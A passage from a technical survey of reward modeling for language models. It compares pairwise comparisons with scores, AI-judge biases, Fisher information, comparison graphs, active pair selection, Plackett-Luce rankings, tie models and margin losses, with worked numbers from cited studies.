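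GPT-3.5 gave both scores and comparisons. For the comparisons, the researchers told it to choose one of two responses, ran every pair in both orders, and recorded a tie if its choice changed. Its choice depended on which response came first for 47.1% of pairs. GPT-4's scores and comparisons disagreed 50% of the time in a small sample. Both models are now several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence about current judges.

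The reasons for the mismatch are unclear. In one of the paper's examples, people who compared two responses preferred the denser one, which raters had penalized for its density. The abstract describes the opposite pattern, with raters rewarding density and people who compare responses caring more about accuracy. Both patterns may occur, but neither explains the mismatch in general.

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. When people compared Alpaca's responses with answers from an older OpenAI model, random responses won 33.9% of the time, the ratings-trained model's picks won 39.2% and the comparison-trained model's picks won 45.1%. When people rated the same kinds of answers instead, the gains over random Alpaca responses were 5 points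 for the ratings-trained model and 4.3 for the comparison-trained model.

The paper concludes that each evaluation method favors the model trained on the same kind of label. The evidence for this is decent when the evaluators compare responses, but weak when they rate them, because the lead there is only 0.7 points and a win rate on 553 instructions has a standard error of about 2 points. It is safer to conclude that comparing revealed an advantage for the comparison-trained model that rating did not. That advantage may be real, or it may consist of features that stand out when responses are compared.

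### How comparing goes wrong

Comparisons have errors of their own. Some judges favor the response they see first. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is like giving that response a bonus $b$:

$$P(A\text{ wins when shown first})=\sigma(q_A-q_B+b).$$

If A comes second, the bonus goes to B. When the two orders are averaged, equally good responses each have exactly a 50% chance of being chosen, and a better response has a chance above 50% whatever the size of $b$. Order effects are therefore fairly easy to deal with, but this takes twice as many judgments.

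Bias toward an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone, is harder to remove than position bias. If response A sounds more confident than response B, it has an advantage in either order, and the reward model will learn to treat confidence as part of quality. Scores can contain the same bias, but seeing two responses side by side makes the difference in tone more noticeable, especially when they are otherwise equally good.

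*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested how strongly such features affect AI judges. The judges were four open-weight models, two Llama and two Qwen, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. One experiment used MT-Bench, a set of 80 varied questions with answers from six language models. The researchers recorded which of two answers a judge preferred. They then had another model, told not to change any facts, rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, more complex or more flattering, and asked the judge again.

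Judges flipped their preference in about 35% of cases when they compared answers and in 9% when they scored each answer from 1 to 7. They compared the answers in both orders, so the difference is not due to favoring the answer shown first. Comparisons flipped more often for every judge and every feature, at rates between 25.5% and 42.5%, while the rates for scores were between 7% and 12%.

These flips are not always errors. The researchers had no correct answers for MT-Bench, and a rewritten answer may really be clearer. A low flip rate doesn't by itself mean a judge is accurate, since a judge who gave every answer a 5 would never flip.

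The paper's other experiment, which deals with both objections, used 400 prompts, each with three formatting instructions that a program could check. The researchers told the judges to consider only whether a response followed these instructions. When two responses followed all of them equally well, the judges gave identical scores 85% to 93% of the time, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. The researchers then made responses that broke one, two or all three instructions sound more assertive. The two larger judges became much less accurate at comparing these with a correct response, especially when the assertive one broke only one or two instructions. Their accuracy when scoring hardly changed, so the scores weren't stable merely because the judges ignored quality.

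Coarse scoring categories may be part of the reason. If a judge favors an assertive tone by 0.3 points, that rarely turns a 5 into a 6, but it can decide any comparison between two responses of nearly equal quality. Coarse scores hide small biases like this one from a reward model, along with small differences in quality.

It is uncertain how far this extends beyond the experiment, which covered three features, one criterion and judges that answered without reasoning first. Tripathi and colleagues excluded OpenAI's GPT models, partly because those models strongly favored one position. They also tested only AI judges, so the 35% and 9% are not direct evidence about people.

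### Newer AI judges

More recent studies with AI judges have mixed results. In JudgmentBench, language models grading legal work, like the attorneys, recovered the intended order better by comparing answers than by using the rubrics. But nobody had deliberately made the worse answers in that study look better. Reinforcement learning constantly pushes a language model toward whatever its judge rewards, which is closer to the situation that Tripathi and colleagues created.

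Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured how much the result depends on the choice of judge. The key quantity is

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_{sj}^2},$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance between the language models under evaluation and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ is the variance that comes from individual judges favoring particular models. It is the highest reliability that one judge can reach, however many questions it marks. When four AI judges compared answers with those of a fixed opponent in both orders, the value was 0.986. With scores from 0 to 5 from a panel of nine judges, it was between 0.600 and 0.792 on four sets of questions.

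The nine judges included a deliberately weak one and an outdated one. With only the six current judges, the values for scores rise to between 0.798 and 0.929, and the advantage of comparisons shrinks considerably. Without the oldest language models, the confidence interval for comparisons starts as low as 0.824, below three of the four values for current judges' scores. Anand's claim that comparisons remain above every value measured for scores, even allowing for uncertainty, therefore does not hold for the current judges. Better instructions also help. On the MT-Bench questions, replacing a generic rubric with the benchmark's own instructions, 1-to-10 scale and reference answers raised the value for scores from 0.623 to 0.798.

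Even a value of 0.986 shows only that the judges agree about which language models are better. They could agree because they share a bias, such as a preference for an assertive tone. Anand also found that a language model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. For two equally good answers, that corresponds to adding about 0.17 to the first answer's Bradley-Terry score. Only about 16% of the published evaluations that Anand examined reported controlling for order effects.

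Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeated each judgment 50 times with two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. On average, 13.6% of the comparisons went against the judge's most common verdict. The judges often preferred one response even though their average scores for the two responses differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. Yagubyan takes this to mean that forced choices exaggerate very small differences.

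The study deliberately used 29 pairs of good responses, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so close to the top of the scale that scores had little room to separate them. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models need unstable verdicts on close pairs to estimate how far apart responses are, although a single verdict is misleading when recorded as a clear win. The study also reports that GPT-4o-mini favored the first response, but this result is hard to interpret because the order is described as randomized between trials.

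## How much does one comparison teach compared with one score?

A developer can't use error rates alone to decide which kind of judgment to pay for, because a comparison provides at most one bit of information. How much it provides depends on which two responses are compared.

### The information in one comparison

Suppose judges compare A and B repeatedly, and we want to estimate the gap in latent quality, $\Delta=q_A-q_B$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A wins with probability $p=\sigma(\Delta)$. Let $y$ be 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses. The log-likelihood of one result is

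$$y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p),$$

and its slope with respect to $\Delta$ is $y-p$. A win therefore pushes the estimate up with a force of $1-p$, and a loss pushes it down with a force of $p$. At the true gap these pushes average zero, and their variance is $p(1-p)$. Statisticians call this variance the *Fisher information* of one comparison. With $n$ comparisons, the variance of the estimated gap is approximately $1/\big(np(1-p)\big)$.

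| True gap | Share that A wins | Information per comparison | Variance of the estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 4.0/n |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.235 | 4.3/n |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 5.1/n |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 9.5/n |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 22.1/n |

After 100 comparisons of two responses, the standard error of the estimated gap between them is 0.20 if they are equally good and 0.47 if the gap is 3. When one response nearly always wins, another win barely helps distinguish a gap of 3 from a gap of 4.

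Scores behave differently. Suppose each score equals the response's quality plus noise with variance $s^2$, and judges give half of the $n$ scores to each response. Each average then has variance $2s^2/n$, so their difference has variance $4s^2/n$, whatever the gap. (This assumes a fine scale with no top or bottom. On a 1-to-5 scale, large gaps get squeezed.)

Whether comparisons or scores measure the gap in quality between two responses more precisely depends on $s$, the standard deviation of the noise in a single score. If judges perceive each response with the same noise in both formats, the Bradley-Terry model implies that $s$ is about 1.28. An estimate of the gap from $n$ scores, split evenly between the two responses, then has a variance of 6.6/$n$. At this noise level, comparisons are more precise up to a gap of about 1.5, where the better response wins 81% of the time, and scores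 are more precise for larger gaps.

Comparisons do better at small gaps partly because there are only two responses. Scores also measure the overall level of quality, which is wasted effort if we only want the gap. With two equally good responses, $n$ comparisons estimate the gap with 39% less variance than $n$ scores. With many equally good responses, all compared equally often, the level is only one unknown among many, so scores waste little effort on it, and comparisons give about 22% *more* variance than the same number of scores.

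### The order is easiest where the gap is hardest

Getting the order right is a different problem from measuring the gap. If the estimated gap is approximately normal, it has the right sign 95% of the time when the true gap is 1.645 standard errors from zero. This requires

$$n\approx\frac{2.7}{\Delta^2\,p(1-p)},$$

or about 46 comparisons at a gap of 0.5, 14 at a gap of 1 and 6 at a gap of 2. The approximation is crude for so few comparisons. At a gap of 2, a majority of three is already right 96% of the time, and at a gap of 3 a single comparison is right 95% of the time.

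Measuring the gap with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 17 comparisons when the gap is 0.5, 38 when it is 2 and 89 when it is 3. Lopsided pairs are useful to a developer who only wants to know which response is better, but they provide little information about how much better it is.

### What a label costs in time

These figures count labels, but developers pay for time. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, published revised figures for the seven crowd experiments described earlier, in which the scoring version of each task took between 1.4 and 2.3 times as long as the comparison version. (The revision also weakens the case for comparisons a little. The error rate for scored distances falls from 46% to 20%, and scores now do slightly better on taglines, 42% against 44%.)

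If each item appeared in only one pair, subjects made half as many comparisons as scores, and each comparison took 0.9 to 1.5 times as long as a score. So comparing may have been faster per item but not per label.

For chatbot answers, judges probably spend most of their time reading, and they have to read two answers to make one comparison. If a comparison therefore takes twice as long as a score, $n$ comparisons should be measured against $2n$ scores. With equal noise, the scores then give a lower variance even for equally good responses, at 3.3/n against 4/n for the comparisons. Comparisons can still do better if seeing answers side by side reduces judges' noise enough, or if scoring takes extra time, as it did for the lawyers who filled in rubrics.

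### The minimax theorem

In the 2014 paper that first reported the crowd experiments, Shah and colleagues worked out whether either format gains an advantage as the dataset grows. They used the *minimax* error. The worst case for a method of estimating qualities is its largest average squared error over all possible true qualities, and the minimax error is the smallest worst case that any method can achieve.

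Let there be $d$ responses and $n$ judgments. If judges score every response equally often, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$, the minimax squared error per response is

$$s^2\,\frac dn.$$

Now suppose that judges instead compare every pair equally often under Thurstone's model, where the noise in the perceived difference has standard deviation $t$ and every quality lies between $-B$ and $B$. If $n$ is large enough and both $t$ and $B$ are known, the minimax error per response lies between

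$$0.0008\,\kappa\,t^2\,\frac dn\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,t^2\,\frac dn,\qquad \kappa=\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2B}{t}\right)\Big(1-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2B}{t}\right)\Big).$$

Both errors are proportional to $d/n$, so doubling the number of judgments halves the error in either format, and doubling the number of responses doubles it. The choice between formats therefore depends on the noise levels $s$ and $t$ and the range of qualities $B$, but not on the size of the dataset. The range matters because $\kappa$ becomes tiny when some responses almost always beat others. The 22/n in the table reflects the same problem.

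However, the constants are too loose to use for choosing between the formats. Even in the most favorable case, where all qualities are nearly equal, $\kappa$ is 0.25 and the upper bound is 400,000 times the lower one. With $B=t$, they differ by a factor of more than 500 million, and the theorem guarantees that comparisons are better only if scores are about 100 times as noisy. The 2015 paper's simulations, which also set $B=t$, suggest a much lower threshold. The error per response never exceeded about $9t^2d/n$ on well-connected graphs, so comparisons would have been better whenever scores were more than three times as noisy, and perhaps at a much lower ratio. The authors' advice is more useful than the bounds. They suggest first collecting a few judgments in both formats on items with known answers and using them to estimate the two noise levels.

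### Chains, stars and complete graphs

Any connected comparison graph identifies every gap, but some give much larger errors than others. Suppose a developer has 100 equally good responses and a budget of 9,900 comparisons. Judges could compare each response only with the next one (a chain), every other response with a single central one (a star), or every pair (a complete graph).

| Graph | Comparisons per joined pair | Largest standard error of a gap | Total squared error grows like |
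|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 100 | 2.0 | between d³/n and d⁴/n |
| Star | 100 | 0.28 | d²/n |
| Complete | 2 | 0.20 | d²/n |

Each link in the chain has a variance of 4/100, or 0.04. The gap between the two ends is the sum of 99 links, so its variance is 3.96. In the star, any two responses are at most two links apart. The complete graph has only two comparisons per pair, but each gap is also estimated from 98 indirect routes through the other responses.

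The growth rates in the last column come from Shah and colleagues, who derive them from the graph's *Laplacian*. This is a matrix $L$ with the property that, for any list of numbers $v$,

$$v^\top L v=\sum_{j<k} f_{jk}\,(v_j-v_k)^2,$$

where $f_{jk}$ is the share of all comparisons that pair $j$ with $k$. Think of $v$ as an error in the estimated qualities. If $v^\top Lv$ is small relative to the size of $v$, the error hardly changes the gaps that judges compared, so the data do little to correct it. In a long chain, an error that rises slowly from one end to the other is of this kind. The second-smallest eigenvalue of $L$, written $\lambda_2$, measures the worst such error, and the total squared error is at most a constant times $t^2d/(\lambda_2 n)$. Connected graphs have $\lambda_2>0$, but for a chain it shrinks like $1/d^3$, compared with $1/d$ for a star or a complete graph.

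In the paper's crowd experiments on circles, ages and distances, complete graphs gave the most accurate estimates and chains the least accurate, as the theory predicts. But a complete graph of 100 responses needs at least 4,950 comparisons. When fewer comparisons are available, the paper recommends an *expander*, a sparse graph without bottlenecks. Each response is compared directly with only a few others, but short paths connect it to almost all the rest. An expander has the same growth rate as the complete graph.

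If the central response in the star is much worse than the others, nearly every comparison has a predictable winner and carries little information. The growth rates don't reflect this weakness. A developer who compares every new response with the same weak reference answer has this problem.

### When a network shares what it learns

A reward model doesn't estimate a separate quality for each response, so the Laplacian no longer describes its data directly. A typical preference dataset would be too small for separate estimates anyway. It has $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ responses, while Sun and colleagues cite a lower bound on the order of $N\log N$ random comparisons for estimating $N$ separate scores.

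Pukdee and colleagues extend the idea of connectivity to a whole class of reward models. Take two candidate reward functions $f$ and $g$, and let $\Delta_f$ and $\Delta_g$ be the gaps that they assign to a pair. The connectivity is

$$\lambda=\inf_{f,g}\;\frac{\mathbb E_{\text{training pairs}}\big[(\Delta_f-\Delta_g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test}}(f-g)},$$

where the variance is taken over test responses to the same prompt and averaged over prompts. A low value means that two reward functions can nearly agree on the training pairs and still disagree about the responses that matter. If every response has its own separate score, $\lambda$ is equivalent to the Laplacian's $\lambda_2$.

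Their theorem bounds the average squared error of the learned gaps by a quantity proportional to

$$\frac1\lambda\left(\text{complexity of the class}+M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $M$ is a constant that depends on the range of the rewards. It assumes independent samples, bounded rewards, a class that contains the true reward, data that fit Bradley-Terry with that reward, and training that finds the exact minimum of the loss. (An appendix treats the case where the class doesn't contain the true reward.)

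A second theorem turns this into a bound on accuracy. A learned gap has the right sign whenever its error is smaller than the true gap, which the paper calls the *margin*. For any threshold $k$, the share of correctly ordered test pairs is therefore at least the share with a margin of $k$ or more, minus a penalty proportional to $1/(k^2\lambda)$. Large margins and high connectivity both help. But when the researchers multiplied an artificial reward by a larger factor, margins grew and connectivity fell, because more of the training pairs involved the same few high-reward responses. Choosing pairs to raise connectivity improved accuracy only when the margins were already large.

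They also trained four reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different real dataset, then tested them all on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, with labels from a stronger reward model.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

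SHP has the smallest margins but beats both safety-oriented datasets, which suggests that connectivity matters. However, there are only four datasets, and the two with the lowest connectivity rank in the opposite order from what their connectivity would predict. UltraFeedback also has the advantage of being tested on its own kind of prompt.

Sun and colleagues' convergence result shows how quickly a neural reward model approaches the truth. Their bound on the error in the predicted preference probabilities shrinks, apart from logarithmic factors and the network's depth, like

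$$n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)\beta}{(1+\alpha)\beta+D}},$$

where $D$ is the number of entries in the embedding, $\beta$ measures how smooth the true reward is, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how rarely the data contain near-certain outcomes. The proof requires Bradley-Terry preferences, a true reward that depends smoothly on a known embedding, a sparse network of suitable size with bounded weights, and training that gets close to the global minimum.

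With $\beta=2$ and $\alpha=1$, halving this bound takes about 11 times as much data if the embedding has 10 entries, and about $2^{1025}$ times as much if it has 4,096. The theorem shows that the error approaches zero as the data grows, but it doesn't explain why 10,000 or 100,000 comparisons are enough in practice. Presumably human preferences depend on far fewer features than the embedding has entries, or on features that the language model has already made easy to extract.

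The paper converts errors in probability to errors in the reward gap by dividing by roughly $p(1-p)$. This factor is again the Fisher information, and it is largest when $p$ is near $1/2$, which explains the paper's advice to compare responses of similar quality.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

The most informative pair for estimating a table of scores may be useless for training a reward model. Suppose the reward is $\eta x$, where $x$ is a single feature and $\eta$ is its unknown weight. If two responses differ by $\delta_x$ in the feature, one comparison carries information $\delta_x^2\,p(1-p)$ about $\eta$, where $p$ is the probability that the first response wins. Comparing two identical responses gives no information about $\eta$, even though the outcome is as uncertain as possible. For $\eta=1$, the information is 0.20 at a gap of 1 and 0.42 at a gap of 2. It peaks at 0.44 for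 a gap of 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time, and falls to 0.17 at a gap of 5.

With many features, the information from a set of comparisons is the matrix

$$\mathcal I=\sum_i(\phi_{i,1}-\phi_{i,2})(\phi_{i,1}-\phi_{i,2})^\top p_i(1-p_i),$$

where $\phi_{i,1}$ and $\phi_{i,2}$ are the features of the two responses in pair $i$. Equally good responses can now be very informative, provided that they are good in different ways. If one answer is more accurate and the other is clearer, the verdict shows how judges trade accuracy against clarity.

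Sun and colleagues used a strong reward model, with noise added, as the annotator. They generated ten responses to each prompt and compared either the two in the middle of the ranking or the best with the worst. Training on the middle pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model, even though their outcomes were the least predictable. Comparing responses to different prompts helped most in this case. Selecting pairs this way requires an existing reward model, but randomly drawn pairs had quality differences similar to those in the middle pairs, so ordinary datasets may well contain too many pairs of nearly equal responses.

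*Active selection* tries to find informative pairs automatically. The developer trains a reward model on some labels, uses it to choose the next pairs, collects labels for them and trains again. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) compared eight selection rules on two datasets and three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. One rule picks the pairs with predicted probabilities closest to one half, and another picks the pairs with the largest predicted gaps. A third, *D-optimality*, picks the set of pairs that maximizes the determinant of $\mathcal I$, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. It favors pairs with uncertain outcomes that differ in ways the set doesn't yet cover. Shen and colleagues report that two rules from classical experimental design, applied to the features in the network's last layer, gave the best and most stable results.

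The method is circular, since $p_i$ depends on the reward the developer is trying to learn. Liu and colleagues note that such designs often rely on local approximations to the reward model, so a poor early model can lead to poor choices of pairs. They also describe methods that select the annotator along with the pair, which makes sense when some annotators know the subject better than others.

No rule for choosing which pairs to compare is best at every noise level. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, simulated the ranking of items such as school essays, where each item has its own score. Picking the least predictable pairs recovered the ranking best at low and moderate noise. At the highest noise level, a rule that aims to spread the estimated scores apart, relative to their uncertainty, did better.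 The paper also cites a meta-analysis of 101 real assessments, which suggests that about 10 comparisons per piece of work are usually enough for a reliable scale. A response in a preference dataset typically gets only one comparison.

Active selection is riskier when an AI system provides the labels. *Optimal design* theory usually treats errors as random, but an AI judge may consistently favor certain features. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) points out that such errors can balance out over an ordinary sample of pairs but no longer do so once an algorithm changes the mix. For example, a judge might overrate long answers to simple questions and underrate them on hard ones. If the algorithm selects mostly simple questions because it rates them more informative, the reward model will learn to favor long answers. Comparing the judge's labels with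 people's on randomly drawn pairs would not reveal the problem, so the check has to include the pairs that the algorithm selected.

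## How do losses use rankings, ties and strength of preference?

A developer can choose a loss that uses rankings, ties and graded comparisons directly instead of reducing them to plain pairs. This choice affects how much the model learns from each label, and sometimes which response it ranks first.

### Rankings as repeated choices

Suppose a judge ranks responses A, B and C by picking the best of the three, then the better of the remaining two. Suppose also that every pick follows Luce's choice axiom, so the probability of picking a response is proportional to $e^r$, where $r$ is its reward. If the rewards are 2, 1 and 0, the judge picks A first with probability

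$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^1+e^0}=0.665,$$

and then prefers B to C with probability $e/(e+1)=0.731$. The ranking A, B, C therefore has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. For $K$ responses numbered from best to worst, the same reasoning gives

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_K)=\prod_{j=1}^{K-1}\frac{e^{r_j}}{\sum_{l=j}^{K}e^{r_l}}.$$

This is the *Plackett-Luce model*, and its loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. With two responses, it becomes the Bradley-Terry model. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) describes both models as pervasive in language model post-training, which includes RLHF.

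Fang and colleagues explain that a judge can produce the same probabilities without working in stages, by perceiving each response's reward once, with Gumbel noise, and sorting the responses by the results. Every pair within a ranking therefore follows the Bradley-Terry model. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, A ranks above B in 73.1% of rankings, the same as if C were absent. If the judge ranks only the first few responses, the product stops after the term for the last one ranked.

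### Splitting a ranking into pairs

Developers can also split a ranking into all its pairs and use the ordinary logistic loss. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF. According to Lambert, its judges ranked 4 to 9 responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. The loss is the average over these pairs:

$$-\frac{1}{\binom K2}\sum_{i<j}\log\sigma(r_i-r_j).$$

The sum treats the pairs as independent judgments, which they aren't. For three responses with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, independent verdicts on the three pairs would form a cycle 12.7% of the time, but a ranking can't contain one. The verdicts also share noise. If three responses are equally good and a judge ranks A above B, A probably looked better than usual to that judge, so it also ranks above C with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2.

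*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that this dependence made the reward model overfit in a single pass when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so the model trains on it eight times in one pass. The researchers therefore kept all the pairs from a prompt together in one training step. Lambert adds that averaging within each prompt prevents long rankings from dominating. Without it, a ranking of nine would count six times as much as a ranking of four.

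The Fisher information shows how much the pairs from one ranking overlap. The table gives the number of independent comparisons that would estimate the rewards as precisely as one ranking, assuming the responses are equally good and their rankings follow Plackett-Luce.

| Responses ranked | Pairs | Worth with the Plackett-Luce loss | Worth with the all-pairs loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.25 |
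| 4 | 6 | 3.83 | 3.60 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.34 | 10.80 |

A ranking of nine responses is worth about three times as much as a ranking of four. Summing the loss over pairs gives the longer ranking six times the weight, and averaging over pairs gives both the same weight, so neither method is quite right.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared the two losses more generally. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features and that judges follow Plackett-Luce. Under these conditions both methods converge to the true weights. For a fixed $K$, the error shrinks at the rate

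$$\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $n$ is the number of rankings. The proven bound for the Plackett-Luce loss has an additional factor of $K^2$, but the authors think this comes from a loose proof. With enough data, the Plackett-Luce loss is the more efficient of the two, because it uses the full likelihood.

Zhu and colleagues checked this in simulations with three features and 10 to 500 rankings. The error fell for both losses as the number of rankings grew. The Plackett-Luce loss had the smaller error, by a wider margin for rankings of nine items than for rankings of four. This is consistent with the table, where the all-pairs loss needs about 6% more rankings of four or 14% more rankings of nine to match the Plackett-Luce loss. These differences are modest, and the simulated judges followed the Plackett-Luce model exactly.

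Convergence is also limited here, because rankings, like pairs, provide little information about features that rarely differ between the responses. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four responses in which a policy that always picks the highest learned reward falls short of the best response by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the reward is learned from. To fix this, they judge each policy by its lowest plausible value given the data, which penalizes responses that the data hardly cover.

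The all-pairs loss assumes less about how people rank than the Plackett-Luce loss does. Suppose a judge ranks from the bottom up, repeatedly removing the worst response with probability proportional to $e^{-r}$. With rewards of 2, 0 and 0, the best response comes first in 82.5% of this judge's rankings, compared with 78.7% under Plackett-Luce. Every pair still follows Bradley-Terry, so the all-pairs loss remains correct while the Plackett-Luce loss is slightly wrong. People may also rank long lists carelessly. Zhu and colleagues cite advice to ask for preferences among no more than seven options, fewer than InstructGPT's judges sometimes had.

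Interest in whole-ranking losses continues in robotics, where feedback can be scarce. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) trains reward models for simulated control tasks on rankings from a vision-language model, which processes images as well as text. Each training round collects only one new trajectory of at most 500 steps, because trials on a physical robot would be costly and sometimes dangerous. The paper objects that splitting a ranking into pairs keeps the data but discards their joint structure. That is correct, although the pairs still determine the full ranking, and the split loses only the fact that a single judgment produced them all.

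### Ties

A tie has no chosen and rejected response, so the plain logistic loss can't use it. Many developers discard ties or don't allow them. Wang and colleagues required a choice because they wanted annotators to look closely at small differences. They still had to drop 22% of pairs because the average of each pair's three most similar labels rounded to zero. According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), Meta collected four strengths of preference for its Llama 3 models, merged the top two, and discarded pairs with either of the weaker two, even though annotators had preferred one response.

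Discarding ties loses evidence that two responses are close in quality. Suppose ten judges compare A and B, nine declare a tie and one prefers A. Without the ties, A has won every comparison and the fitted gap between them is infinite. If each tie counts as half a win for each response, A's share is 55% and the gap is 0.20.

Two older models give ties a probability of their own. In the Rao-Kupper model (1967), the judge perceives the difference in quality with logistic noise and names a winner only if the difference exceeds a threshold. With a reward gap $\Delta=r_A-r_B$ and a threshold of $\ln\lambda$,

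$$P(A\text{ wins})=\sigma(\Delta-\ln\lambda),\qquad P(B\text{ wins})=\sigma(-\Delta-\ln\lambda),$$

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. If $\lambda=1$ there are no ties and the model is Bradley-Terry. Davidson's model (1970) instead keeps the odds of a win against a loss at $e^\Delta$ and sets

$$P(\text{tie})=\frac{\nu\,e^{(r_A+r_B)/2}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+\nu\,e^{(r_A+r_B)/2}},$$

where $\nu$ controls how common ties are. The table uses $\lambda=2$ and $\nu=1$, so equally good responses tie a third of the time in both models. The last two columns show the gap that a Bradley-Terry model would learn from unlimited data.

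| True gap | Judges follow | Ties | Learned gap, ties dropped | Learned gap, ties as half a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rao-Kupper | 27% | 1.31 | 0.90 |
| 1 | Davidson | 31% | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 3 | Rao-Kupper | 7% | 3.62 | 2.80 |
| 3 | Davidson | 18% | 3.00 | 1.93 |

Dropping ties and counting each tie as half a win for each response both keep the two responses in the right order, but both can distort the estimated gap between them. Dropping ties exaggerates the gap if judges declare a tie whenever two responses seem closer than some threshold, but it causes no distortion on average if ties follow Davidson's model. Counting ties as half a win shrinks the gap in both cases.

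Liu and colleagues argue that tie models are unnecessarily complicated because reward models don't need to predict ties. They also object that $\lambda$ needs tuning and that finer scales would need more such parameters. The first point is fair, but the second is less convincing because training can estimate $\lambda$ along with the network's weights, and a symmetric five-level scale needs only two thresholds.

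One experiment tested the simpler approach, which counts a tie as half a win, using a strong reward model in place of human judges. The number of training pairs stayed at 32,768 while the share of ties varied. On new pairs from the same dataset, accuracy rose from 92.2% without ties to between 92.7% and 93.4% with 25% to 75% ties for a small Llama model, and from 93.6% to between 94.7% and 95.3% for a small Gemma model. Results were mixed on RewardBench, a benchmark of responses from other sources. Llama scored 76.6% without ties and 75.5% to 77.5% with them, while Gemma scored 83.2% without ties and 82.4% to 84.9% with them. Both models failed when trained only on ties, because giving every response the same reward fits such data perfectly.

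The paper concludes that some ties improve learning, but the benchmark results support this only weakly. Still, accuracy held up with three quarters of the pairs tied, even though every tie replaced a decided pair. The ties also made the predicted probabilities much more accurate. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, the average logistic loss against the simulated preference probabilities fell from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma and from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama. Decided pairs alone tend to push the rewards too far apart, and ties bring them closer together.

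### Margins and weights

When judges also say how much better a response is, the simplest approach is to turn their answer into a number $m$. Wang and colleagues use 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The *margin loss*, which Meta introduced with Llama 2, subtracts this number inside the logistic curve. The *scaled loss*, which Wang and colleagues propose, multiplies the whole loss by it:

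$$L_{\text{margin}}=-\log\sigma(\Delta-m),\qquad L_{\text{scaled}}=-m\log\sigma(\Delta).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's.

The margin loss keeps falling as the lead grows, so a margin of 3 for "much better" does not set a target lead of 3. For a pair with $m=3$, the loss is 0.69 at a lead of 3, 0.05 at a lead of 6 and 0.0009 at a lead of 10. If all judges agree, the scores diverge with or without a margin. In practice, training ends after a limited number of steps, and the margin changes which pairs it concentrates on. At a lead of 2, the multiplier on the gradient is 0.12 without a margin and 0.73 with a margin of 3, so strong preferences keep producing large updates for longer.

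The margin loss also has the same formula as a Rao-Kupper win with $\ln\lambda=m$. The Rao-Kupper model assigns the remaining probability to ties, but margin training doesn't assign it to any outcome. With equal rewards and a margin of 1, each response wins with probability 0.27, which leaves 0.46 unassigned. The loss is therefore not the likelihood of a judge who always picks a winner, and it exaggerates reward gaps. If 75% of judges slightly prefer A and 25% slightly prefer B, a margin of 1 gives a reward gap of 1.78, compared with 1.10 under Bradley-Terry.

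The scaled loss works as if each comparison appeared $m$ times in the dataset, as Wang and colleagues point out. When judges disagree about a pair, the best-fitting gap satisfies

$$\sigma(r_A-r_B)=\frac{\text{total strength of the verdicts for }A}{\text{total strength of all verdicts}}.$$

The reward model thus learns a strength-weighted preference instead of the share of judges who prefer A. Suppose six judges slightly prefer A and four much prefer B. With the plain loss, the model scores A above B by $\ln(6/4)=0.41$. If the scaled loss gives slight preferences a weight of 1 and strong ones a weight of 3, the totals are 6 for A and 12 for B, so the model scores B higher by $\ln(12/6)=0.69$.

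Like the plain loss, the margin loss favors A here, by 0.40. A margin can increase the pull of a single judgment, but only up to 1, so the combined pull of four judges is at most 4. With the scaled loss, each judge's pull can reach 3.

A third way to use strength is to convert each verdict into a *soft label* $z$ between 0 and 1 and minimize

$$-z\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)-(1-z)\log\sigma(r_B-r_A).$$

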